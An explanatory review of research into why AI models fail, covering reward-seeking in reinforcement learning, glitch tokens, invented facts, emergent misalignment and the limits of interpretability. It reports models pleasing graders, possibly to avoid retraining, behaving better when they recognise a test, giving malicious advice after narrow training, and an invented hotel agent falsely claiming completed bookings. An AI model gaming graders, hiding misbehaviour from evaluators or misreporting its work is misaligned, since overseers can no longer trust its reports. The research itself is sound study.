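Each of these experiments finds the cause of one behaviour. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls for a general theory of how training produces behaviour. It compares developers to film-makers who leave mistakes to be corrected in post-production. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men in response to prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model stayed as biased as before.

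Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before its training ends, correct training that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property they want. Developers can already use a model's size and the computing power available to make good estimates of how accurately it will predict text, but they have had much less success with bias or safety. For example, making women half of the doctors in the training data does not reliably make them half of the doctors in a model's pictures, so knowing that the data are a cause is not enough to predict the size of the effect.

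Research on memorisation has gone further by testing a specific prediction based on an idea about how training works. Biderman and others predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments found no such effect, which counted against the prediction, but later studies with better methods did find it.

This argument also affects what interpretability can contribute. Models trained the same way from different random starting points can develop different internal mechanisms, and even when the broad mechanism is the same, the individual neurons involved may vary. A description of particular neurons may therefore fit only one model, while a theory of training could apply to every model that a given method produces. Biderman and colleagues still value interpretability, and some of their best examples combine it with experiments on training.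 They also accept that someone could predict an outcome without understanding what drives it, for example by fitting a curve to past training runs.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) is a step towards such a theory. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They want to replace arguments about these pressures with quantities that researchers can compare. An earlier model from Redwood Research has a similar aim. It describes AI systems as having motivations because this helps to predict their decisions, without assuming that anything inside them resembles a motivation.

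The December framework makes a testable prediction that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader wants. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts. With ten kinds of task, each kind gets 1,000 attempts, which may be plenty for the model to learn a separate trick for each, but with a thousand kinds, each gets only ten. The model can practise working out what the grader wants in all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds of task there are.

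*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis using a simplified mathematical model. In this model, the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training must be for reward-seeking to prevail.

To test the prediction, a developer could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task with equal computing power, then measure each copy's preference for graders using Højmark and colleagues' method. If the preference did not grow with the variety of tasks, the prediction would be wrong. The tasks would need to be equally difficult and well graded in each group, because a larger collection might also contain more tasks that reward cheating.

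A positive result would be awkward for developers, whose usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more varied tasks. It would also raise doubts about OpenAI's training in beneficial traits. A model might improve on 44 benchmarks because it had become more truthful or because it had become better at pleasing graders. Contrasting beliefs about graders and users would help to tell which had happened.

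### Where different mechanisms give the same responses

Højmark and colleagues point out that their method cannot show why a model wants a grader's approval. A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval only to avoid being retrained, so that it can pursue some other goal later. Either model would break the promise when it thought graders rewarded finishing the task, and keep it when it thought they rewarded honesty, but the two might behave very differently once graders had no power over them. Evaluators could try to stage that situation, but a model that suspected a test would have reason to keep pleasing the grader.

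The same uncertainty affects simpler failures. In the arithmetic experiment, a model might follow suggestions because it has learned that they are usually right, or because it copies any letter that comes after the word "suggested". Someone could test which explanation is correct by telling the model that the person making the suggestion is usually wrong. A model that copies letters would still follow the suggestion, while one that considers the source's reliability might stop.

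In principle, behavioural experiments can distinguish any two mechanisms that would ever produce different behaviour. If two mechanisms gave the same response to every possible input, an evaluator interested only in failures would have no reason to care which one a model had. But to tell mechanisms apart in practice, someone has to think of an input on which they differ, and a capable model accepts more inputs than anyone could try.

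Lack of access is a more ordinary obstacle. Højmark and colleagues could study snapshots of o3 because some of them worked at OpenAI. Outsiders can change the prompts they send to a commercial model, but they can't retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up reward. They can retrain open models such as gpt-oss-120b, and they can study training where developers have released the data and intermediate snapshots. Otherwise, they have to build small models. The one that Soubki and colleagues used had about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they trained each copy for only 100 updates. An outsider who suspects that a reward causes some failure can test the idea on a model of that size, but only the developer can confirm that the commercial model was trained with the same reward and try training it without that reward.

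## What interpretability has explained about particular failures

Changing a model's prompts or training can show what affects its behaviour without showing what happens inside it. For a few failures, researchers have proposed an internal cause and tested it by altering the model's weights or activations.

### Strings that models could not repeat

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were grouping embeddings into clusters when they noticed that the same few strange tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept appearing near the clusters' centres. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that token, it answered "distribute".

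Other such tokens made a version of GPT-3 claim that it couldn't hear, insult the user, spell out a different word or reply "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that caused trouble. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". They suspected that the vocabulary came from text full of usernames and fragments of shop software, and that developers had left most of this text out of the training data.

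Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this guess into a detection method. In many models, each training step shrinks every embedding slightly, and only tokens that occur in the text get adjustments that offset the shrinking. If each step multiplies an unused embedding by 0.99999, then after 500,000 steps its length is

0.99999^500,000 ≈ 0.007

of what it was. A very short embedding therefore suggests that the model hardly ever saw the token. For models in which this measure does not work, Land and Bartolo checked how closely each embedding resembled those of tokens known to be unused.

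They tested the method on OLMo, an open model with public training data, and found that the embeddings closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. They then checked whether OLMo could repeat the 993 tokens whose embeddings looked most suspicious, and it failed on 175. Testing all 49,575 tokens raised the total only to 191, so those 993 included more than 90 per cent of the failures.

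A comparison between models also supports the explanation. GPT-J has the same vocabulary as GPT-2 but learned from different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 faulty tokens in GPT-J, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". They confirmed at most 67 in either of the two GPT-2 versions they tested, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" was not one of them. The models differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than retraining one model on each set of text would give.

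The explanation also held for models whose weights are secret. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a vocabulary with some open models, and they failed on many of the tokens that were faulty in those models. Claude 2.1 failed on some tokens that Land and Bartolo had picked out from its vocabulary, but the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different vocabulary, handled them all.

A single cause now explained a long list of odd replies. Tracing the tokens further back then showed that they had different sources and needed different repairs. Some came from a single document in the text used to build the vocabulary, and others came from software that turned pictures of flags into emoji. Land and Bartolo supplied a fix for the flag software, and Google's Gemma team fixed a separate vocabulary error after hearing from them.

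### How "glitch token" came to cover more

People now call these strings glitch tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues catalogued them and their symptoms, and built a detector that looks for clusters of embeddings. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) instead searches for tokens that make a model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, and reports better results across ten models. Looking at behaviour may therefore be the best way to find these failures, even though embeddings helped to explain them.

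*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines glitch tokens entirely by behaviour. A token counts as a glitch if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, 12 to 20 per cent of the vocabulary is faulty in the ten models tested, whereas Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1 to 1 per cent. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in the Llama 3 model of the same size.

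Rare training data probably does not explain all of the additional tokens, and it may not explain most of them. Between 15 and 29 per cent of the glitch tokens fail only the counting test, and a model may miscount the letters of a word it has seen millions of times.

Repairs give some evidence about where the fault lies. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same team had earlier edited the embeddings of glitch tokens, which cut the average rate of unsafe responses from 96.36 to 2.87 per cent. In the *GlitchPatch* tests, which used the broader definition, editing embeddings repaired 58 per cent of tokens, so the embedding matters in many of these cases.

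But the most effective repair changes the model's input rather than the model itself. One model described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts. Adding a space split the string into two ordinary tokens, and the model then correctly described a library of icons. *GlitchPatch* therefore replaces each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, choosing the replacements by trial. It repaired 85 per cent of glitch tokens without breaking any normal ones, compared with 25 to 71 per cent for three methods that alter the model's internals. Developers have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever they change the model's weights.

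The replacements have to be selective. In a simpler version, the researchers stopped Llama 3.1 from forming any glitch token. This repaired 37 per cent of the glitch tokens but broke nearly 10 per cent of the normal ones, many of which are built from the faulty ones, so the total number of glitch tokens went up.

In July 2026, users found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes responded to a prompt of a few words and a dash, or just three dashes, with a long piece of unrelated writing. Glitch tokens probably did not cause this, although *GlitchPatch* also cites it as a recent example. The post that *GlitchPatch* cites, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, suggests that the model was continuing the user's prompt as if it were unfinished text.

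*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin’s Nerdy Things, 2026), a personal blog post, tested this idea. When a message broke off after the word "post" in a document's header, some replies began with "_id", as if to complete "post_id". When an ordinary sentence broke off, Opus 5 pointed this out all 12 times. With no other instructions, it answered three dashes with a document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials. With an added instruction that it was chatting with a user, it did so in none of 24 trials.

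Rare tokens are a poor explanation for the dash failure, because dashes are common in training text and a one-line instruction solved the problem without changing how they are tokenized. Tokenizing them differently might do nothing. Both failures are odd replies to odd strings, but a classification by cause would separate them.

### Invented facts about people

When a user asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a record of him. When researchers gave it the start of a sentence about Batkin to complete, outside any conversation, it wrote that he plays pickleball. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines what stops the model from guessing in conversation.

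They built a more readable approximation of the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used this approximation to work out which features influenced one another, then tested these influences by turning features up or down in the real model.

A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default whenever a user asked the assistant a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppressed them, which let the model answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write, an error that fits this account. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, although the model lacked the knowledge to cite one of his papers.

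| Question about | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Turned up "known answer" features | The model named a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan | Turned down "known answer" features | It sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Turned up "unknown name" features | It still did not decline to answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Turned down "known answer" features | It eventually declined to answer |

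The third result does not fit the simplest version of the account. In the other cases, the researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary. The experiments show that these features can affect whether the model answers, but other parts of the model probably matter too.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had already found features for known and unknown names in a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B. Altering those features affected whether the model treated a question as answerable. Since a different team found them in another company's model, the mechanism is probably not peculiar to Claude. It is also compatible with the statistical argument that training rewards guessing. That argument explains why models learn to guess, but not why Haiku guessed about Karpathy and declined to guess about Batkin.

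If the account is right, it distinguishes hallucinations in which the model answers because it recognises a name, even though it lacks the requested fact, from other kinds. It also predicts that models will invent answers about obscure facts more often when the person is famous. Evaluators could test this by asking about equally obscure facts about people who differ in fame. One mistake about Karpathy illustrates the account but is not enough to establish it.

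Turning down the "known answer" features stopped the false answer about Karpathy but also made the model hesitate to answer about Michael Jordan, so the experiments did not produce a general fix. For that, a developer would need to show that the change reduced false answers more than correct ones.

### Narrow training that made models broadly malicious

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for the spread of bad behaviour they saw in their model trained on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on incorrect advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

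Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features. This one had 2.1 million. They asked the model 44 questions before and after the harmful training and calculated, for each feature,

average activity after training − average activity before.

Researchers took the 1,000 features that stood out most and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused malicious answers. They then subtracted the ten with the strongest effect from the badly trained models' activations, which reduced the malicious answers.

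The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several other features involved sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Bad car advice is more likely to come from a villain, so training on it makes the model more likely to imitate a villain in other situations too, for example by recommending bank robbery. This would explain why Evans and colleagues saw no harmful advice when the users in the training examples wanted insecure code for a class, since a helpful teacher might also write such code.

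The finding linked several failures, since training on bad code, bad health advice or bad car advice strengthened the same feature. It also showed that a single misalignment score hides differences in behavior. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Adding the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. None of the badly trained models behaved exactly as any single feature would predict.

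The feature also gave an early warning. It became clearly more active when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Malicious answers appeared only when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. This is promising, but evaluators would also need to know how often the warning is false. For example, the feature might become more active in a model trained to write dialogue for villains, without that model becoming dangerous to users.

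Wang and colleagues largely reversed the damage by training the model that wrote insecure code on good examples. After 35 steps with four examples of secure code each, its misalignment score was 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice instead brought the score down to 0.5 per cent. A developer could have tried this retraining without knowing about the persona, so its success does not show that finding the persona helped with repair. Subtracting the feature is a repair that does depend on having found it.

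Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested how general the account is in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, and found similar features in four open models. Adding single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and features could also bring misaligned models back to nearly normal behaviour. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. That fits the explanation, but testing whether such stories are necessary would require training a model without them.

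A feature that researchers find in a misaligned model might describe the change without explaining it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by identifying the relevant directions in the activations before anyone has trained a misaligned model. It also uses random directions as a control, which helps rule out that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect.

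*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes an experiment that would help to separate the two explanations, which both predict malicious answers. The experiment gives a model harmful training while making it preserve how each character answers a questionnaire. If the assistant still became malicious, the model could have moved towards a villain while keeping its characters distinct.

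### Right answers by the wrong method

Some models get the right answer by an unreliable method, as the chatbot in the protection-money example did. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied this by training two copies of a very small language model to turn English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. A request might ask for a "url" when the database calls it "website". During training, one copy saw the database's schema, which contains the names the database actually uses. The other never saw a schema, so it had to memorise which names usually went with which words.

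| | Memorising copy | Copy trained with schemas |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names, tested as trained | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| Entire query correct, tested as trained | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| Entire query correct after adding or removing the schema | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Cases that passed the internal test | 59% | 76% |

For the internal test, the researchers changed one name in the schema and measured

Δ = preference for the correct name with the original schema − the same preference with the altered schema.

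A case passed if it met three rules, which together were meant to show that the model was using the schema consistently. First, the change had to affect the preference by more than a set amount. Second, copying the model's activations at that name from the original run into the altered one had to recover at least 90 per cent of the effect. Third, the copying had to work at the layer where it worked most often in other cases.

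Habibi and colleagues conclude that the internal test reveals a failure that accuracy hides. The test separates the copies by 17 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the accuracy of the names. But the share of entirely correct queries separates them by 22 points and requires no access to the model's internals. The first rule does not need activations either, since it compares only the scores the model gives to possible next words.

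The memorising copy also passed the internal test in most cases. An evaluator who did not know how a model had been trained could not tell from a 65 per cent pass rate which method the model used. The paper also gives two different figures for how much more sensitive the copy trained with schemas was to altered names, 1.23 in the text and 0.93 in a table.

Evaluators could get clearer evidence from a behavioural test that gives both copies a database in which the web address is called "link" instead of "website". A model that reads the schema should write "link", while one that relies on memory would probably write "website". The internal evidence is more useful for showing researchers where to look for the mechanism. In the copy trained with schemas, three early layers accounted for 89 per cent of the cases that passed.

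### The cases on the four tests

None of these studies measured whether raters agree more often on a category once they know its internal cause. Definitions of a glitch token differ so much that two careful teams could report very different counts for the same model. The other three tests had mixed results.

| Case | Prediction of new cases | Help with repair | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | Strong, including for closed models | Strong, though the best repair works from outside | Many odd replies traced to rare training data |
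| Invented facts | A clear prediction, not yet tested widely | Changed individual answers | Splits one kind of error from the rest |
| Emergent misalignment | Early warning in the models studied | Subtracting features works, but so does retraining | One account covers several kinds of bad training |
| SQL queries | Weaker than whole-query accuracy | Not tested | Splits correct answers by method |

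Glitch tokens are the best explained of these failures, partly because the proposed cause is simple and leaves a trace that researchers can compare with public training data. The explanation also requires little knowledge of the model's internal computation. Researchers can predict that a rare token will cause trouble without knowing why one token produces an insult and another produces the word "banana".

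Most of these investigations began with a good description of behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues could compare a question the model answered with one it declined, and Wang and colleagues had 44 questions that reliably produced the problem. Habibi and colleagues knew which copy had memorised because they had trained it to. Glitch tokens are a partial exception. They stood out among the embeddings before anyone saw them cause failures, but nobody knew they mattered until Rumbelow and Watkins asked models to repeat them.

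Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what the misconduct looked like, an automated grader could recognise it, and the training that caused it was short. Developers investigating an unknown problem after months of varied training would have none of these advantages.

Researchers also chose to publish these cases because they had found something. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples are a biased sample. Many of the prompts involved things the model did well, such as writing rhymes, so even that quarter is not a success rate for explaining failures. To estimate such a rate, researchers would have to choose a set of failures before looking inside the model and report every attempt to explain them, including the unsuccessful ones.

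## What interpretability would have to add to evaluation

Researchers have explained a few failures by looking inside models, but they chose which explanations to publish. An evaluator deciding whether to pay for such work needs to know in advance what would count as success. An internal explanation should show whether failures that look alike have different causes and whether failures that look different share one. It should also help evaluators predict failures before anyone observes them, identify a change that affects the failure and little else, and hold across models and training runs. The method behind it should explain enough failures at an acceptable cost.

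An invented example shows what passing and failing would look like. A company's agent books hotels. In 900 of 1,000 test runs, it makes a booking and reports it correctly. In the other 100, it tells the user it has made a booking when it hasn't, which the company catalogues as a "false completion report". Researchers then find a "done" signal, a pattern in the model's activations that is usually strong after a successful booking and weak before one. The signal is strong in 60 of the false reports, as if the model had wrongly registered the booking as made, and weak in the other 40, as if the model had registered the booking as unfinished but claimed success anyway.

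| Requirement | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate failures that look alike | Showing the agent the booking record prevents 54 of the 60 strong-signal failures and 4 of the 40 weak-signal ones | It prevents 36 of the 60 and 24 of the 40, the same share of each |
| Unite failures that look different | A strong signal also precedes runs where the agent skips sending a receipt, and turning it down prevents both failures | A strong signal precedes both, but turning it down prevents only the false reports |
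| Predict a failure before anyone observes it | From the signal in half-finished refunds, researchers forecast false reports in 12% of refunds, and later tests find 11% | Later tests find 2% |
| Change the failure and little else | Turning the signal down cuts false reports from 100 to 45, and the agent still confirms 895 of its 900 real bookings | False reports fall to 45, but the agent also denies 300 real bookings |
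| Hold across models and training runs | The same search finds a signal that passes these tests in a retrained copy and in the next model | It finds one only in the original model |
| Cover enough failures at acceptable cost | One team explains 20 of the catalogue's 40 entries before the developer replaces the model | It explains two |

Each result also has to be more useful than what the company could learn with less effort. Suppose the 60 strong-signal failures all follow a payment page that timed out. Anyone reading the traces could then sort the failures without access to the model, and the signal would have helped mainly by drawing attention to the timeouts. The company could also block any report of a booking that lacks a valid reservation number, which would stop all 100 false reports without explaining them. The signal would be more useful for claims that no outside record can confirm,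 such as an agent's claim to have read a contract carefully.

A catalogue shared by several companies needs findings that apply across models, though a developer repairing one model doesn't need the signal to exist in others. The number of failures a team can explain depends on how quickly models change. If each explanation takes three months and the developer replaces the model after six, the team will explain two failures. To explain 20, it would have to finish one about every nine days. Explaining two could still be enough if those failures caused most of the harm.

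### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's distinction between observation, intervention and counterfactuals to set limits on what researchers can claim. Its main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

Observation can show that a pattern *h* in the activations goes with refusal:

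P(refusal | *h*) ≠ P(refusal).

This supports the claim that researchers can predict refusal from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the pattern to decide whether to refuse, because an earlier step might produce both the pattern and the refusal.

In an intervention, researchers set the pattern to a new value *h*′ and compare P(refusal | do(*h* = *h*′)) with the usual refusal rate. A difference shows that changing the pattern changes refusal on the kinds of prompts they tested. It does not show that the pattern is the only route to refusal, or that the change would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).

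A counterfactual claim is about one particular case, such as whether a model that helped with a harmful request would have refused it if *h* had been different. The answer applies only to that run unless researchers also know how the pattern works in others. Developers are better placed than doctors to test such a claim, because they can rerun a prompt with one activation changed. But they still have to decide what else to hold fixed. If other parts of the model compensate for the change, the rerun may show no effect even though the pattern mattered the first time.

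Joshi and colleagues warn in particular against concluding that we understand a model's behavior because we can control it. Adding a direction to a model's activations may make it more honest even if the model has no internal variable for honesty. Similarly, turning down the "done" signal could prevent false reports even if the signal isn't the agent's record of what it has done.

A review of 50 papers examined 186 claims to see how often researchers overstate their evidence. It found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the experiments supported. The review calls these mismatches "potential gaps" because a verb such as "encodes" may just be the field's customary wording.

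Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state what has to be true for an experiment to support its causal conclusion. For example, researchers often copy activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. They usually assume that the copying activates only routes the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this assumption can fail.

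Lin and Liu had two people code 30 interpretability papers, and neither found a section on such assumptions in any of them. In 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements, a measure of success took the place of the missing assumptions.

The coders found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Such a section would normally be in the main text, so this result is weak evidence. The coders also agreed poorly on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. An audit of ten papers is better evidence because its coder also searched the main texts. That coder found no dedicated section either, although six papers discussed some of their assumptions. But only one person did the coding, and Lin and Liu did not choose the papers at random.

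Lin and Liu's proposed remedy doesn't depend on these counts. Researchers would say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if the assumptions are wrong. The hotel researchers, for instance, would have to assume that turning down the "done" signal doesn't just make the model hesitant about everything. They could test this by making random changes of the same size. If the random changes prevented as many false reports, the signal would not explain the failure. Lin and Liu accept that such statements could become boilerplate, so reviewers would have to check that the tests were real.

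### Whether interpretation can count as evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could itself be a kind of evaluation if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Developers could then use it to fix known failures, detect bad reasoning behind acceptable answers, and anticipate failures that nobody had thought to test for.

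In one example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. It writes "el doctor", which is a valid translation. It may have chosen the masculine because that is the default in Spanish, or because it associates doctors with men. Suppose researchers find a neuron that produces the masculine word, but all the doctors in the training examples are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could be responding to either occupation or gender, and researchers would need other sentences, such as ones about female doctors and male nurses, to tell which.

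Those sentences would also reveal the bias without anyone examining the neuron. But researchers who knew what the neuron responds to could detect the bias in a single translation, whereas a behavioural test needs a whole set. Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards. They rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible.

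In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues more broadly that AI researchers inherited Alan Turing's assumption that behaviour is sufficient evidence of intelligence. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether their conversation could pass for a person's. Academic psychologists similarly restricted themselves to studying behaviour from about 1913 until the late 1950s, when they began to study internal processes again. Konigsberg wants AI evaluators to make the same change but keep their behavioural tests. A test score cannot show that a system reasons, because a system that looks up its answers in an enormous table could get the same score.

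How much this matters for a failure catalogue depends on what its entries describe. "False completion report" describes only what the agent did, so behaviour is enough to establish it. If the company renamed the entry "lying", it would be claiming something about what the model registered internally, which the traces might not support. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers need to see varied behaviour to work out what an internal state represents, so the activations alone could not settle that question either.

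### Complexity, random networks and rival explanations

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that researchers will manage to trace a large model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits (connected groups of components). An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while people can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

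Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to more than a decade of weak results from interpretability research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

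A model's size is a stronger argument against explaining the whole model than against explaining one failure. Rare training data explained hundreds of glitch tokens, though not why each produced its particular odd reply. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to only one way of looking inside models. They favour studying patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule, and the "done" signal could be such a pattern.

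Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed and built them. He also lists cases where studying a network's internals led to better models. But he largely agrees with the sceptics on safety, and says most gains there seem to have come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design.

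Interpretability methods can also find convincing structure where there is none. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results in which several methods, including probes and causal experiments, produced plausible explanations of random networks.

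Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had learned nothing because their weights were random. A second language model described the resulting features, and the researchers scored the descriptions by how well they predicted when each feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models. But features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

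In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random instead. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The closest matches came from a version whose features had to stay near random starting directions, though training could still supply up to 36 per cent of each direction, measured by squared length (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). When the directions could not change at all, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training them did matter.

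Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. In the more realistic version, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, and do not conclude that the tools are useless.

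The hotel researchers could guard against this problem by feeding the same transcripts to a copy of their model with random weights. If they found an equally good "done" signal in the copy, the original signal might reflect words in the transcripts, such as "confirmed", rather than anything the model had learned.

Even a real mechanism may fit several descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list many possible explanations. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers found 85 circuits in the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. That makes about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them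 incompatible with one another.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when a network had to learn several tasks, so it is hard to say how many a large language model would have. An evaluator doesn't need to choose between explanations that predict the same failures and the same result from every repair. If they predict different results from a repair, developers can try that repair.

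### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Some interpretability researchers now judge their own work in this way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests of whether the work helps with a real problem. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and think they would have progressed faster with such tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from an autoencoder's features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

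The team's main example of success is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored zero for misalignment on existing tests but had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an internal pattern linked to this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This is useful to evaluators because it suggests the original score was misleading. To treat 8 per cent as the model's real rate, they would also need to know how much misaligned behaviour a random internal change of the same size would cause.

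One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what practical use their theories would have. Joshi and colleagues raise the separate problem that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if researchers have found something that works the same way in both. Showing this requires causal evidence, so practical tests do not remove the need for it. Practical tests also have not settled whether interpretability makes models safer. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural methods handle poorly.

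### How a catalogue entry would change

The hotel company's entry would begin with a definition of a false completion report, some examples and a note that the cause was unknown. Once researchers found the "done" signal, they would record that it was strong in 60 of 100 cases, along with the model version and method. They would not change the definition, because a correlation does not show that the signal causes the false reports.

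If turning the signal down prevented false reports and random changes did not, the company could add two provisional subtypes, "strong signal" and "weak signal", and list the repairs that worked for each. These names would be safer than "mistaken" and "dishonest", because the experiment would not show what the signal represented. If turning the signal down also stopped the agent from skipping receipts, the company could link the entry for skipped receipts to the strong-signal subtype.

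The subtypes would belong in a shared catalogue only after they had been replicated in other models. Even then, the catalogue's maintainers should keep the original entry so that people without access to the activations could still use it and compare new traces with old ones. Those people could also apply the subtypes if each had a sign visible without the activations, such as a payment timeout.

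Often the company should leave the entry as it is. If the same repair works for both subtypes and both predict the same future failures, the company has no reason to divide them. If the signal exists only in a model that the developer is about to withdraw, a dated note is enough.

Some failures don't need an internal explanation. Potts points out that, as far as the public knows, OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery without finding a circuit for it. If researchers found one now, they could note it in the entry for sycophancy, but they would have reason to change the definition only if the circuit helped them find flattery that existing tests had missed.
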